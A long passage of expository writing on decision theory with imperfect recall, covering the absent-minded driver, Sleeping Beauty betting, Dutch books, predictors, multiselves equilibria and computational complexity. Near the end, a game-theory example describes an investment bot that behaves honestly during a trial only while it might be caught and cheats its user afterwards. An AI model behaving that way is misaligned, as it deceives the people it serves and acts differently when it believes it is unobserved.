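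$$\varepsilon\sum_{s\text{ shows }o}N(s)\,[\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\,]=\varepsilon\,N(o)\,[\,C(o,a)-C(o,b)\,].$$

So when π shifts probability from *b* to *a* in all the states that look alike, ex ante value changes at a rate equal to the sum of *N*(*s*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) over those states minus the sum of *N*(*s*)*Q*(*s*, *b*). If *a* had a higher causal value than *b*, and π sometimes performed *b*, this shift would improve the policy. An optimal policy cannot be improved, so it never performs such a *b*.

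Suppose the driver plans to drive on with probability ½. The rate for driving on is 1 × 2.5 + ½ × 1 = 3, and for turning off it is 1 × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Raising the probability of driving on by one percentage point should then gain about 0.01. The plan's value at the bar rises from 1.25 to 1.2597, a gain of 0.0097. The 0.0003 difference comes from trips on which the shift changes what he does at both exits.

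The proof needs the small shift, so it covers only agents who can randomise. Even then, the theorem supports the driver's plan only weakly. Turning off and driving on are equally good at *p* = 2/3, so once he is at an exit, CDT gives him no reason to choose that probability over any other.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer went further in a 2022 paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world.) Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate its main characterisation for problems with one observation: a policy passes the causal test with thirding exactly when shifting a little probability towards any single act would not, to first order, increase the policy's ex ante value.

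### Double halving

Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She can also reason her way to the best policy by starting from a probability of ½ for heads when she wakes.

Suppose the experimenters then tell her it is Monday. If she is an ordinary halfer, she has given probability ½ to heads and ¼ to each of the two tails wakings. Ruling out Tuesday leaves ½ for heads and ¼ for tails, so her probability for heads rises to 2/3. If she is a double halfer, she still answers ½. Conitzer (2015) notes in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* that halfers do not all agree on how to extend their answer to other problems.

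The general form of double halving assigns probabilities to complete sequences of events. It rules out the sequences in which the present observation never occurs and rescales the prior probabilities of the rest, regardless of how often the observation occurs in each. "Awake, and it is Monday" occurs once whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at ½.

Double halving works with EDT. Here, an EDT agent assumes that whatever she does now she also does every other time she makes the same observation, while her responses to other observations stay as they are. Let π′ be her policy with its response to *o* changed to *a*, where *a* may be a randomised act. The value of *a* is then

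$$E(o,a)=\sum_{z\text{ contains }o}\frac{P(z\mid\pi')}{P(o\text{ occurs}\mid\pi')}\,u(z),$$

where *z* ranges over courses of events. Oesterheld derived the companion to Taylor's theorem from this formula. The denominator is the same for every *a*, because the agent's response to *o* can make no difference until *o* has occurred. The courses that never contain *o* also keep their probabilities and utilities. So the act with the highest value of *E* is the act that makes the whole policy best ex ante, given the other responses. If the policy is already optimal, no change at *o* can improve it, and it passes the evidential test.

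The driver always reaches an exit, so an evidential double halfer values each plan at the exit as he did at the bar, at 4*p* − 3*p*². In both places he strictly prefers *p* = 2/3 to any other probability and expects 4/3 from it. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the paradox arises only for thirders.

An outcome with two wakings must count double, and the two pairings agree because one does this through the probabilities and the other through the stakes. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 20 if the coin landed heads. If the price is *c* and she always buys, her expected gain before the experiment is ½(20 − *c*) − ½(2*c*) = 10 − 1.5*c*, so she should buy at any price below 6.67.

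| Beauty's reasoning | Probability of heads | Loss she counts if tails | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and halving | 1/2 | *c* | 10 |
| CDT and thirding | 1/3 | *c* | 6.67 |
| EDT and double halving | 1/2 | 2*c* | 6.67 |
| EDT and thirding | 1/3 | 2*c* | 4 |

A causal halfer ignores the second loss and pays too much for tickets, while an evidential thirder turns down good tickets because she counts that loss in both her credences and her expected payoffs.

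In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used the causal halfer's mistake to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 on heads. A causal halfer considers every ticket fair, and she loses 5 however the coin lands. In 2010 Rachael Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books in this problem and in a range of variants.

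### A Dutch book in coloured rooms

According to Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), Briggs's proof implicitly assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer constructs a case in which she does not.

Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. On waking, she can learn only the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin gives grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin gives "opposite". If she buys every ticket, she loses 2 in each of the four equally likely cases.

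| Monday | Tuesday | Sunday ticket | Tickets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| white | black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| black | white | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| black | grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The Sunday ticket is a good purchase on its own, worth 1 in expectation. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four cases remain, each with one white waking, so thirders and halfers both give each case a probability of 1/3 and "Opposite" a probability of 2/3. A causal reasoner values a ticket that pays 33 on "Opposite" at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and declines to pay 24 for it.

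An evidential reasoner may notice that the white and black rooms are symmetrical. Buying in the white room is then strong evidence that she also buys in the black one. If she buys in both, she gains 18 from the pair of tickets in the two "opposite" cases and loses 24 in the grey case. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. By the same reasoning she buys in the black room, and the bookmaker is guaranteed a profit.

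Her mistake comes from combining this correlation with updating. Being in a white room rules out the case in which Monday is black and Tuesday is grey, the only case where buying in the black room loses money. She therefore credits the white-room purchase with the gains her policy makes in black rooms but leaves out the losses. An updateless agent can believe in the same correlation without making this error, because she values buying in both colours at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3 and refuses.

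Oesterheld's result still holds because his version of EDT keeps the responses to other observations fixed. On that version, the ticket in the white room is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so Beauty declines it. But Conitzer finds it hard to see why she would accept the bet in one room and refuse it in the other. An evidential reasoner who agrees with him cannot just assume that her choices in the two rooms are independent, so she needs another reason to ignore the correlation.

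### Policies that pass without being the best

Both theorems show that each step of the best policy is rational, but neither shows that a policy made of rational steps is the best one. Imagine another highway with two exits that look alike. Taking the first is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so the best policy is to drive on at every exit.

Suppose the driver's policy is always to turn off. He knows that any exit he comes to is the first. Turning off there is worth 1, but if he drives on just this once, he expects to turn off at the next exit and get 0. Turning off is therefore rational under CDT with thirding, although always driving on would earn him twice as much.

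EDT with double halving rejects this policy. If the driver drives on with probability *q* at every exit, his expected payoff is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q(1-q)\cdot 0+q^{2}\cdot 2=1-q+2q^{2}.$$

This is 1 at *q* = 0 and 2 at *q* = 1. An evidential driver compares these values and drives on. The causal test does not detect the improvement because it depends only on the slope, which is −1 at *q* = 0. Any value of *q* between 0 and ½ is worse than never driving on, so *q* must exceed ½ to give a better result.

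Even the worst policy can pass the causal test. The payoff is lowest, at 0.875, when *q* = ¼. A driver with that policy believes he is at the first exit with probability 4/5. Turning off is worth 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 to him, and driving on is worth 4/5 × 0.5 + 1/5 × 2 = 0.8, so he has no reason to change. The two values are equal because the slope of a curve is zero at the bottom as well as at the top.

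An ex ante optimal policy passes the evidential test, and any policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. Tewolde and colleagues attribute these results to Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2022 paper and to earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein.

| Test | Changes it considers | A policy that passes but fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | slight shifts between acts at one decision point | always turning off on the new highway |
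| EDT with double halving | any new response at one decision point | pressing red twice in the button game |
| Ex ante optimality | any change to the whole policy | none |

The policies that pass the evidential test are the multiselves equilibria in which each self controls every occurrence of its decision point. An agent following UDT 1.0 makes the same comparison if it holds its other responses fixed, while one following UDT 1.1 applies the test in the last row. The causal and evidential tests coincide when no decision point can occur twice in one run, which is why pressing red twice passes both.

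Tewolde and colleagues use one game to distinguish all three tests. At one decision point, which can occur twice, the agent chooses left, centre or right. At another it chooses X or Y. It gets 5 if it goes left, then right, and then chooses X, 1 if it goes right at once and then chooses Y, and 0 otherwise. "Centre, then X" passes the causal test because no single deviation would raise the payoff above 0. It fails the evidential test because randomising equally between left and right would yield ½ × ½ × 5 = 1.25. "Right, then Y" yields 1 and passes the evidential test because changing the choice at only one decision point wouldn't improve on it, but the agent could get 1.25 by changing both.

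The gap can also arise when the agent is certain of every fact except its own behaviour. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a case in which Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of earlier awakenings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that she acts alike on the other two occasions. Pressing Right now then raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on both, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right on both. So she presses Right every time and collects $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200.

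If Beauty can randomise, her best policy is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. This policy passes the causal test, as Taylor's theorem implies. But always pressing Right also passes, and CDT gives her no reason to switch from one policy to the other.

Conitzer also identifies a class of problems in which this cannot happen. In what he calls an additive game, Beauty's acts never affect how often she wakes or what she sees, and the effect of each act on her payoff doesn't depend on her other acts. In such a game, a causal thirder who picks the best act on each waking maximises her ex ante payoff, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. The heads tickets are an additive game, but the highway is not, because turning off prevents a visit to the second exit. The button game is not additive either, because the value of one press depends on the other.

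Conitzer doubts that payoffs can settle whether thirding is the correct view of probability, although one might take the result above as evidence that it is. In a variation of the three-awakenings game, a coin leaves the game unchanged 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time Beauty gets $100 for each press of Left. With correct beliefs, she still always presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would always press Left and average $201, even though her belief about the coin would be false.

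*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) reports another condition under which time-consistent policies and ex ante optimal ones coincide. The condition is "A-loss recall", which means that any gap in the agent's memory comes from forgetting one of its own acts. The button game meets this condition, since the second self forgets only the first press, yet neither self would gain by changing only its own press when the policy is to press red twice. The equivalence therefore holds only if a self that reconsiders may also change the instructions for later decision points. The first self would then switch both presses to green.

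### A predictor as another occasion to act

Taylor's proof counts visits to states with the same observation, and some of those visits can happen inside a predictor. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, the agent faces the same choice twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes.

Cooper and colleagues begin with an agent who gives these two possibilities equal probability. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

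$$\tfrac12\times 1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\times 1{,}000=499{,}500$$

dollars, and CDT recommends it. The agent doesn't need to treat its choice as evidence about a box that is already full or empty. It does need to care about the real agent's money while it may be only a simulation, as in the earlier calculation for a simulated agent in counterfactual mugging.

The same method works for a predictor who is right 75% of the time. Such a predictor might toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and run a simulation on tails. The agent then makes one real choice on heads, and one real and one simulated choice on tails, so thirding gives each of these three states a probability of 1/3. One-boxing is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying by 1.5, the expected number of choices, gives $499,000, which is exactly the difference between the two policies' ex ante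 values of $750,000 and $251,000.

Thirding matters more if the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing is still the better policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. A causal thirder also prefers one-boxing, by about $66,667. A causal halfer takes both boxes, because she gives a probability of only ¼ to being the simulation and so expects to lose $50,000 by taking one.

Many predictors do not copy the agent so exactly. Cooper and colleagues consider any part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and ask when the agent can treat that part as though it ran simulations. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if both defect,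 and 0 if only Dorothea cooperates.

Suppose Dorothea cooperates with probability *p* and believes that Theodora then cooperates on each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would behave this way if she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Three simulations on each of two wakings make six in total, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

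The policies that then pass the causal test are cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Their ex ante values are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, respectively. As the theorem implies, the best policy, at about 0.88, passes the test. The worst policy, at about 0.36, also passes, as in the highway example.

This translation into simulations works when the other party's behaviour is a function of a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's acts. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the probabilities of the other party's acts can be written as polynomials in the agent's probabilities without negative coefficients. A party that cooperates with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of cooperating, fails the condition. It never cooperates when *p* is 0, so it must defect whenever all its samples are defections. But when *p*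 is ½, all its samples could still be defections, and it would then defect even though the formula gives it a probability of 1 of cooperating.

When the dependence is merely continuous, the agent can approximate it by imagining more and more samples, and the best policies of the approximate problems converge to those of the real one. When the dependence is differentiable, the agent needs only beliefs that reproduce the effect of small changes in its policy, an approach Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding. The best policy again passes the causal test, for the same reason as in Taylor's proof, which uses only the rate of change.

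The resulting beliefs are hard to take literally. A predictor who ran nine simulations and ignored eight of them would behave just like one who ran a single simulation. The agent's probability of being simulated would rise from ½ to 9/10, but it would still take one box, because it would be as likely to be the simulation that counts as to be real, with a probability of 1/10 for each. So the predictor's behaviour determines the recommended choice but not how likely the agent is to be simulated. A predictor may also run nothing that resembles the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as the agent does, whatever goes on inside it, but a causal decision theorist who rejects that suggestion can still take both boxes.

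The best policy can also fail the causal test when the other party's behaviour changes abruptly, as when a predictor reacts to any randomisation, however slight. Cooper and colleagues prove that in one such problem, the only optimal policy fails the test under every reasonable theory of where the agent is. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, recognises that its act influences what that copy does, and gives no probability to being in a state that cannot occur. They also show that their positive results depend on the other parties randomising independently each time they act.

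## Which equilibria survive mistakes and joint changes of plan?

In a multiselves equilibrium, no single self can gain by changing its action while the others keep theirs. A stricter standard might also require that no group of selves could gain by changing together, or that the policy would still make sense if the agent sometimes acted by mistake. "Robust" could refer to either requirement, and the two exclude different policies.

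### Several selves changing together

If a policy has the highest ex ante expected utility, neither one self nor several selves together can improve on that utility by changing plans, because any change produces another policy, and no other policy has a higher value.

This holds only for changes the agent could have written into a policy. The absent-minded driver would earn 4 by driving past the first exit and turning off at the second, but the two exits are one decision point, so no policy can assign them different actions.

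A multiselves equilibrium has no such guarantee. In the red and green button game, pressing red twice is one, even though both selves could do better by switching together. Requiring an equilibrium to resist changes by larger groups may not help much. Suppose an agent presses a button on twenty numbered occasions, forgetting its earlier presses each time. It gets $10 for pressing green every time, $5 for pressing red every time, and nothing otherwise. Only all twenty selves changing together can improve on always pressing red.

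There is also no limit to how bad such an equilibrium can be. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues show this in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) with a game like the two-button game. Suppose two green presses pay $1 million instead of $10. Pressing red twice is still an equilibrium, because a self that presses green alone gets nothing. The larger prize matters only to a self that is unsure what the other will do. That self should press green if it thinks the other has more than a 1 in 200,001 chance of doing so.

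### A plan for a situation that never arises

Several policies may tie for best and differ only in what they prescribe for situations they rule out. Suppose an agent can go Out, which is worth 3, or In, after which it chooses between 2 and 0. The policies "Out, but 2 if In" and "Out, but 0 if In" are both worth 3 ex ante, because an agent that goes Out never faces the later choice.

An updateless agent that is certain it will go Out has no reason to prefer either policy. If it adopts "Out, then 0" but ends up In, following that policy means giving up 2 units for nothing. An updateful agent there would compare 2 with 0 and take the 2.

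A small chance of error is enough to break the tie. If an agent that intends to go Out goes In with probability ε, the two policies are worth

$$3(1-\varepsilon)+2\varepsilon=3-\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3(1-\varepsilon)+0\cdot\varepsilon=3-3\varepsilon.$$

"Out, then 2" is better by 2ε, however small ε is. The updateless agent can see this without updating, as long as its prior allows for its own mistakes.

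The advantage may still be too small to notice. Tewolde and colleagues describe an agent that could gain one unit by changing its act at a point it reaches with probability ε. The gain is one unit when judged from that point, but only ε when judged ex ante. They prefer the ex ante measure for AI agents and teams, which they think should care about how an act affects overall expected utility. With this measure, the agent also doesn't need to form beliefs about where it is in a situation that its policy rules out. But under this measure, an agent that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best one could keep "Out, then 0" if ε was at most 0.005.

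### Trembling hands and consistent beliefs

Selten's 1975 paper turned this reasoning into a definition, trembling-hand perfection. In a perturbed version of a game, players must give every action at every decision point at least a small positive probability, as though their hands might slip. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

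If every action in the tree above must have probability at least ε, the agent goes In with probability ε. Because it sometimes reaches the later choice, it takes the 2 there as often as it can, with probability 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, this behaviour approaches "Out, then 2", and no sequence of perturbed games leads to "Out, then 0". The same test removes the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game and the writer's threat of idleness, provided that nobody can see the threat and respond to it.

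Trembling-hand perfection requires only that some sequence of perturbed games leads to the policy, so different assumptions about mistakes can support different policies. Suppose the agent can go In by a left door or a right door, forgets which it used, and gets 2 for guessing correctly and 0 otherwise. It should plan to guess whichever door it enters more often by mistake, so planning to guess "left" and planning to guess "right" are both trembling-hand perfect.

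Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, makes less use of mistakes. Each player has a strategy and, at each decision point, a belief about where in the game it is. Given that belief, the strategy must be optimal from every decision point onwards. If the players' strategies reach a decision point with positive probability, the belief there follows from Bayes' rule. Otherwise, it must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if every action had positive probability, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Mistakes therefore help determine what players believe, but players do not have to guard against future mistakes.

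Suppose the two selves in the button game are separate players, and only two green presses pay anything. Pressing red twice is then a sequential equilibrium, because each player is certain that the other presses red and so expects nothing from either button. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because green becomes the better choice if the other player has any chance of pressing it by mistake. If two red presses pay $5, as in the original game, pressing red twice meets both conditions even though two green presses pay $10, because a tiny chance of $10 is worth less than an almost certain $5.

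### What forgetting breaks

If players have perfect recall, every finite game has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, every such equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, explain that neither existence nor this ordering is guaranteed when players forget and can randomise only when they reach each decision.

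Even a game with a single agent may have no sequential equilibrium. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, illustrate this with a game from Piccione and Rubinstein. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees the move. He can stop or continue. If he continues, he forgets chance's move and must choose left or right.

| Chance moves | He stops | He continues and chooses left | He continues and chooses right |
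|---|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Under any policy, he would want to change plans after at least one of chance's two possible moves. The best policy is to stop if chance moves left, and to continue and choose right if it moves right, which is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. But if chance does move left, he would rather continue and choose left, which gives him 3 instead of 2. The opposite policy is to continue and choose left if chance moves left, and to stop if it moves right. That policy is worth 2.5, and he would want to abandon it if chance moved right.

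Halpern and Pass object that the agent cannot make the change of plan he wants in the game as described, because at the last decision point he would have to know the outcome of the chance move. Battigalli objected to similar changes in much the same way.

In this game he can forget his policy as well, because he can work out the best one again at the last decision point. That fails when two policies tie for best. If the payoffs for continuing after chance moves right are −6 and 3 instead of −2 and 4, two policies are each worth 2.5, but they require opposite choices at the end, and a mismatch yields −6. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent who expected to forget his policy might stop whichever way chance moves and take the 2. An updateless agent that recomputes its policy each time it acts needs a fixed way of breaking ties, as Dai's two numbered copies did.

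With a second player, there may be no Nash equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out, adapted from an example Philipp Wichardt published in 2008. A footballer chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets her choice, and chooses again just before she kicks. If the choices differ, she fumbles the kick. If they match, the goalkeeper has to guess the direction.

Suppose the shooter gets 2 for a goal, 0 for a save and −1 for a fumble, and the keeper gets the negative of her payoff. If the keeper jumps left with probability *k*, the shooter's expected payoff is 2(1 − *k*) from choosing left twice and 2*k* from choosing right twice. At least one of these is 1 or more. Randomising at either decision point risks a fumble, so her best reply is always to commit to one side. But the keeper's best reply is then to jump to that side, and the shooter would do better to switch.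 If both players randomise equally between left and right, she averages 0, although committing to either side would give her 1.

### Two repairs

With perfect recall, a sequential equilibrium can be seen equally well as a plan made at the start or as a series of fresh decisions. Halpern and Pass separate these ideas for players who forget. In an ex ante sequential equilibrium, players commit before the game starts to strategies that are optimal even at decision points they don't expect to reach. In an interim sequential equilibrium, they may reconsider at each decision point and switch to another strategy.

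The ex ante version considers only changes that would produce a genuine policy. A player who evaluates a change at one decision point may alter the action there and at any later decision point that can be reached only through it. In the game with chance, the agent can reach the last decision point whichever way chance moves. So when chance moves left, he can change only his decision to stop. If he continued, he would then choose right and get −6, so he keeps to the best policy.

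This rule alone would also permit the opposite policy, worth 2.5. If he follows it and chance moves right, continuing would give him −2, so he stops as planned. Halpern and Pass therefore also allow changes at several decision points at once. Every route to the last decision point passes through one of the two earlier ones, so an agent who can change his plan at both of those can change it at all three, and he switches to the policy worth 3. With this addition, every ex ante sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which for a single agent means that its policy is ex ante optimal.

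Halpern and Pass prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, but their proof lets players randomise over whole strategies before the game and remember which one they drew. The shooter could then solve her problem by tossing a coin beforehand and choosing left twice on heads and right twice on tails. Against a keeper who is equally likely to jump either way, she would average 1, and neither player could do better by changing. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such strategies because the player would have to remember the result of the toss.

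The interim version is harder to define, because a player who remembers switching strategies may know more than the game allows. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, largely avoid this difficulty by having each player choose a program to play for it and deducting the computation used from the player's payoff. The program's internal state then defines what the player knows, and a player may choose to forget because using memory lowers its payoff. Under natural assumptions about the deductions, the ex ante and interim versions coincide. But an equilibrium may not exist. In rock-paper-scissors with a small deduction for randomising, each player always has a deterministic best reply, and no pair of deterministic choices is an equilibrium.

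Lambert and colleagues instead restrict each change to one act on one occasion, as Aumann, Hart and Perry did for the driver. From this idea they derive four kinds of equilibrium:

- In a multiselves agent equilibrium, no such change is an improvement at any decision point the players reach with positive probability. For a single agent, this is the causal test with thirding.
- A multiselves Nash equilibrium is a stricter version for which they admit that their definition is "somewhat contrived".
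- A multiselves sequential equilibrium also covers decision points the players never reach, using beliefs derived from small mistakes.
- A multiselves perfect equilibrium is the limit of multiselves agent equilibria in perturbed games.

Each kind includes all the equilibria of the kinds below it in the list, and some others. With perfect recall, the four kinds reduce to the familiar concepts. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind.

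Lambert and colleagues' proof generalises Gilboa's two-agent version of the driver's problem. It replaces the player with separate agents who each act at most once, so the new game has perfect recall. Agents that share a decision point are interchangeable, and a fixed-point argument shows that the game has a perfect equilibrium in which interchangeable agents behave alike. Their shared behaviour at each decision point gives the original player a strategy. The proof assumes thirding, and they leave open whether an equilibrium always exists under other rules for forming beliefs.

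Such an equilibrium can be a poor one for the player who forgets. In one of their examples, a policeman is chasing an absent-minded driver along a highway with two exits. She escapes if she takes the first exit while he waits further along the highway, or if she passes both exits while he waits at the first. A camera at the second exit ensures that she is caught there. If she drives on with probability *p* and he waits at the first exit with probability *q*, her chance of escape is

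$$p^{2}q+(1-p)(1-q).$$

For any *q* above zero, this curve bends upwards as *p* changes, so one of its endpoints is better for her than anything in between. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as the shoot-out. But it has a multiselves perfect equilibrium, the strictest of the four kinds, at *p* ≈ 0.62 and *q* ≈ 0.45. At these values, turning off now and driving on look equally good to her at an exit if she takes her behaviour at the other exit as given.

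Her chance of escape in this equilibrium is about 0.38. Against the same strategy by the policeman, it would be 0.55 if she always turned off and 0.45 if she always drove on. Her chance is lowest at *p* ≈ 0.62, so in this equilibrium she uses the worst possible reply to his strategy.

The table applies both repairs to several policies for a single agent. The last row uses the highway from the discussion of Taylor's theorem, where taking the first exit is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2.

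| Policy | Multiselves agent equilibrium | Multiselves perfect equilibrium | Ex ante sequential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, then 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Out, then 0 | yes | no | no |
| red twice, when it pays $5 | yes | yes | no |
| red twice, when it pays nothing | yes | no | no |
| the policy worth 2.5 in the game with chance | yes | yes | no |
| always turning off on the highway | yes | yes | no |

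Halpern and Pass's version suits an agent that compares whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does, and also wants sensible instructions for unexpected situations. Lambert and colleagues' versions describe selves that each control one act and cannot commit the others. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are less relevant when a player has more control over its later actions.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

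Even an agent that wants the best policy may be unable to compute it. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) relate the three standards for a policy to three kinds of solution in optimisation. The ex ante value of a policy is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, like the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*², and any polynomial can arise from some game with imperfect recall. The best policy maximises this polynomial. The evidential test requires only that changing the probabilities at any one decision point cannot raise the value, and the causal test only that the polynomial does not slope upward in any direction the probabilities can move.

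They and others have classified the corresponding computational problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The results in the table allow for a tiny error, because an exact solution may require irrational probabilities.

| Problem | Complete for | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| one agent: can any policy reach a given value? | NP | yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution |
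| one agent: find an EDT equilibrium | PLS | searches that improve a solution step by step until no step helps |
| one agent: find a CDT equilibrium | CLS | searches that follow a smooth slope until it levels off |
| several players: is there a Nash equilibrium? | Σ₂ᵖ | questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" |
| several players: is there an EDT equilibrium? | Σ₂ᵖ | as above |
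| several players: find a CDT equilibrium | PPAD | searches where a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution |

The PLS result assumes a fixed limit on the number of actions at each decision point. If the agent requires an exact answer, the question in the first row becomes ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities.

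Researchers believe that CLS is strictly smaller than both PLS and PPAD, and that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. CDT equilibria therefore seem to be the easiest to find. With several players, finding a CDT equilibrium is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game without forgetting. An EDT equilibrium may not exist. In the game with the policeman, each player has only one decision point, so an EDT equilibrium would also be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has none. Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria coincide, so they are equally easy to find.

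CDT equilibria are also easier to recognise. The causal value of a randomised act is an average of the values of the individual actions, so an agent can check a policy by evaluating each action separately. The evidential test requires maximising a polynomial over all the ways the agent could randomise at a decision point, and no simple method is known for the general case.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal reasoning does take less computation, but an agent using it could settle on pressing red twice for $5 when pressing green twice would pay $1 million.

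### What memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an agent would gain by remembering. It defines the value of recall as a player's utility with perfect recall divided by its utility without it. If the absent-minded driver could remember whether he had passed an exit, his best payoff would rise from 4/3 to 4, so the value of recall is 3.

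Berker and colleagues compare a forgetful agent with one that remembers everything it once knew. In one of their examples, the forgetful agent can expect at most 2/3, and the one with perfect recall 3/2. An agent that could also see the result of a hidden chance event would get 2, but they don't count this further gain because the original agent never had that information.

If a single agent plays optimally, forgetting can lower its payoff for only two reasons. It may be absentminded, and so have to act the same way on occasions when it would rather act differently. Or it may forget a chance outcome that it cannot work out from its own policy. Without absentmindedness or chance, an agent that knows its policy can infer everything it has done. In the button game, for instance, the best policy pays $10 whether or not the second self remembers the first press.

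The value of recall has no general upper limit. Suppose the driver's home is at the last of ten identical exits and no other outcome is worth anything. His best policy is to drive on with probability 0.9 at each exit, which gets him home with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. With perfect recall he would always get home, so the value of recall is about 26, and it grows without limit as the number of exits increases. Berker and colleagues show that computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for a single agent. Deciding how best to use a limited amount of extra memory is also NP-hard.

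Perfect recall can make a lone agent worse off if it settles for an equilibrium instead of the best policy. In the button game, an agent that cannot tell the two occasions apart presses green both times under the evidential test and earns $10. With perfect recall, it has three decision points: the first press, the second after green, and the second after red. "Red first, then red whatever happened" is now an equilibrium worth $5. The first self expects that if it pressed green, the second self would press red and the agent would earn nothing. The instruction to press red after green does not lower the ex ante payoff, because the agent never presses green first.

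Berker and colleagues regard such cases as a pathology, since a single agent could always ignore what it remembers, and they show that suitably refined equilibrium concepts avoid them. In the button game, allowing for small mistakes is enough. If the agent sometimes presses green first by accident, it should plan to press green again, which gives its first self a reason to press green on purpose.

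In a game with two players, better memory can hurt both, even when they don't choose a poor equilibrium. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice considers letting an investment bot, Bobble, manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it cheats later, it keeps everything. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it does best to cooperate throughout, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both profit. If Bobble has perfect recall, it will cooperate during the trial and cheat afterwards. Alice foresees this and declines, which leaves both worse off.

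## What changes when other agents can predict the policy?

Alice turned Bobble down because she foresaw that it would cheat after the trial. When others can predict an agent's policy, even instructions that the agent never has to carry out can affect how they treat it.

### A threat that the entrant can see

Consider an entry game like Osborne's, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Incumbent gets | Entrant gets |
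|---|---|---|
| the entrant stays out | 2 | 0 |
| it enters and the incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| it enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

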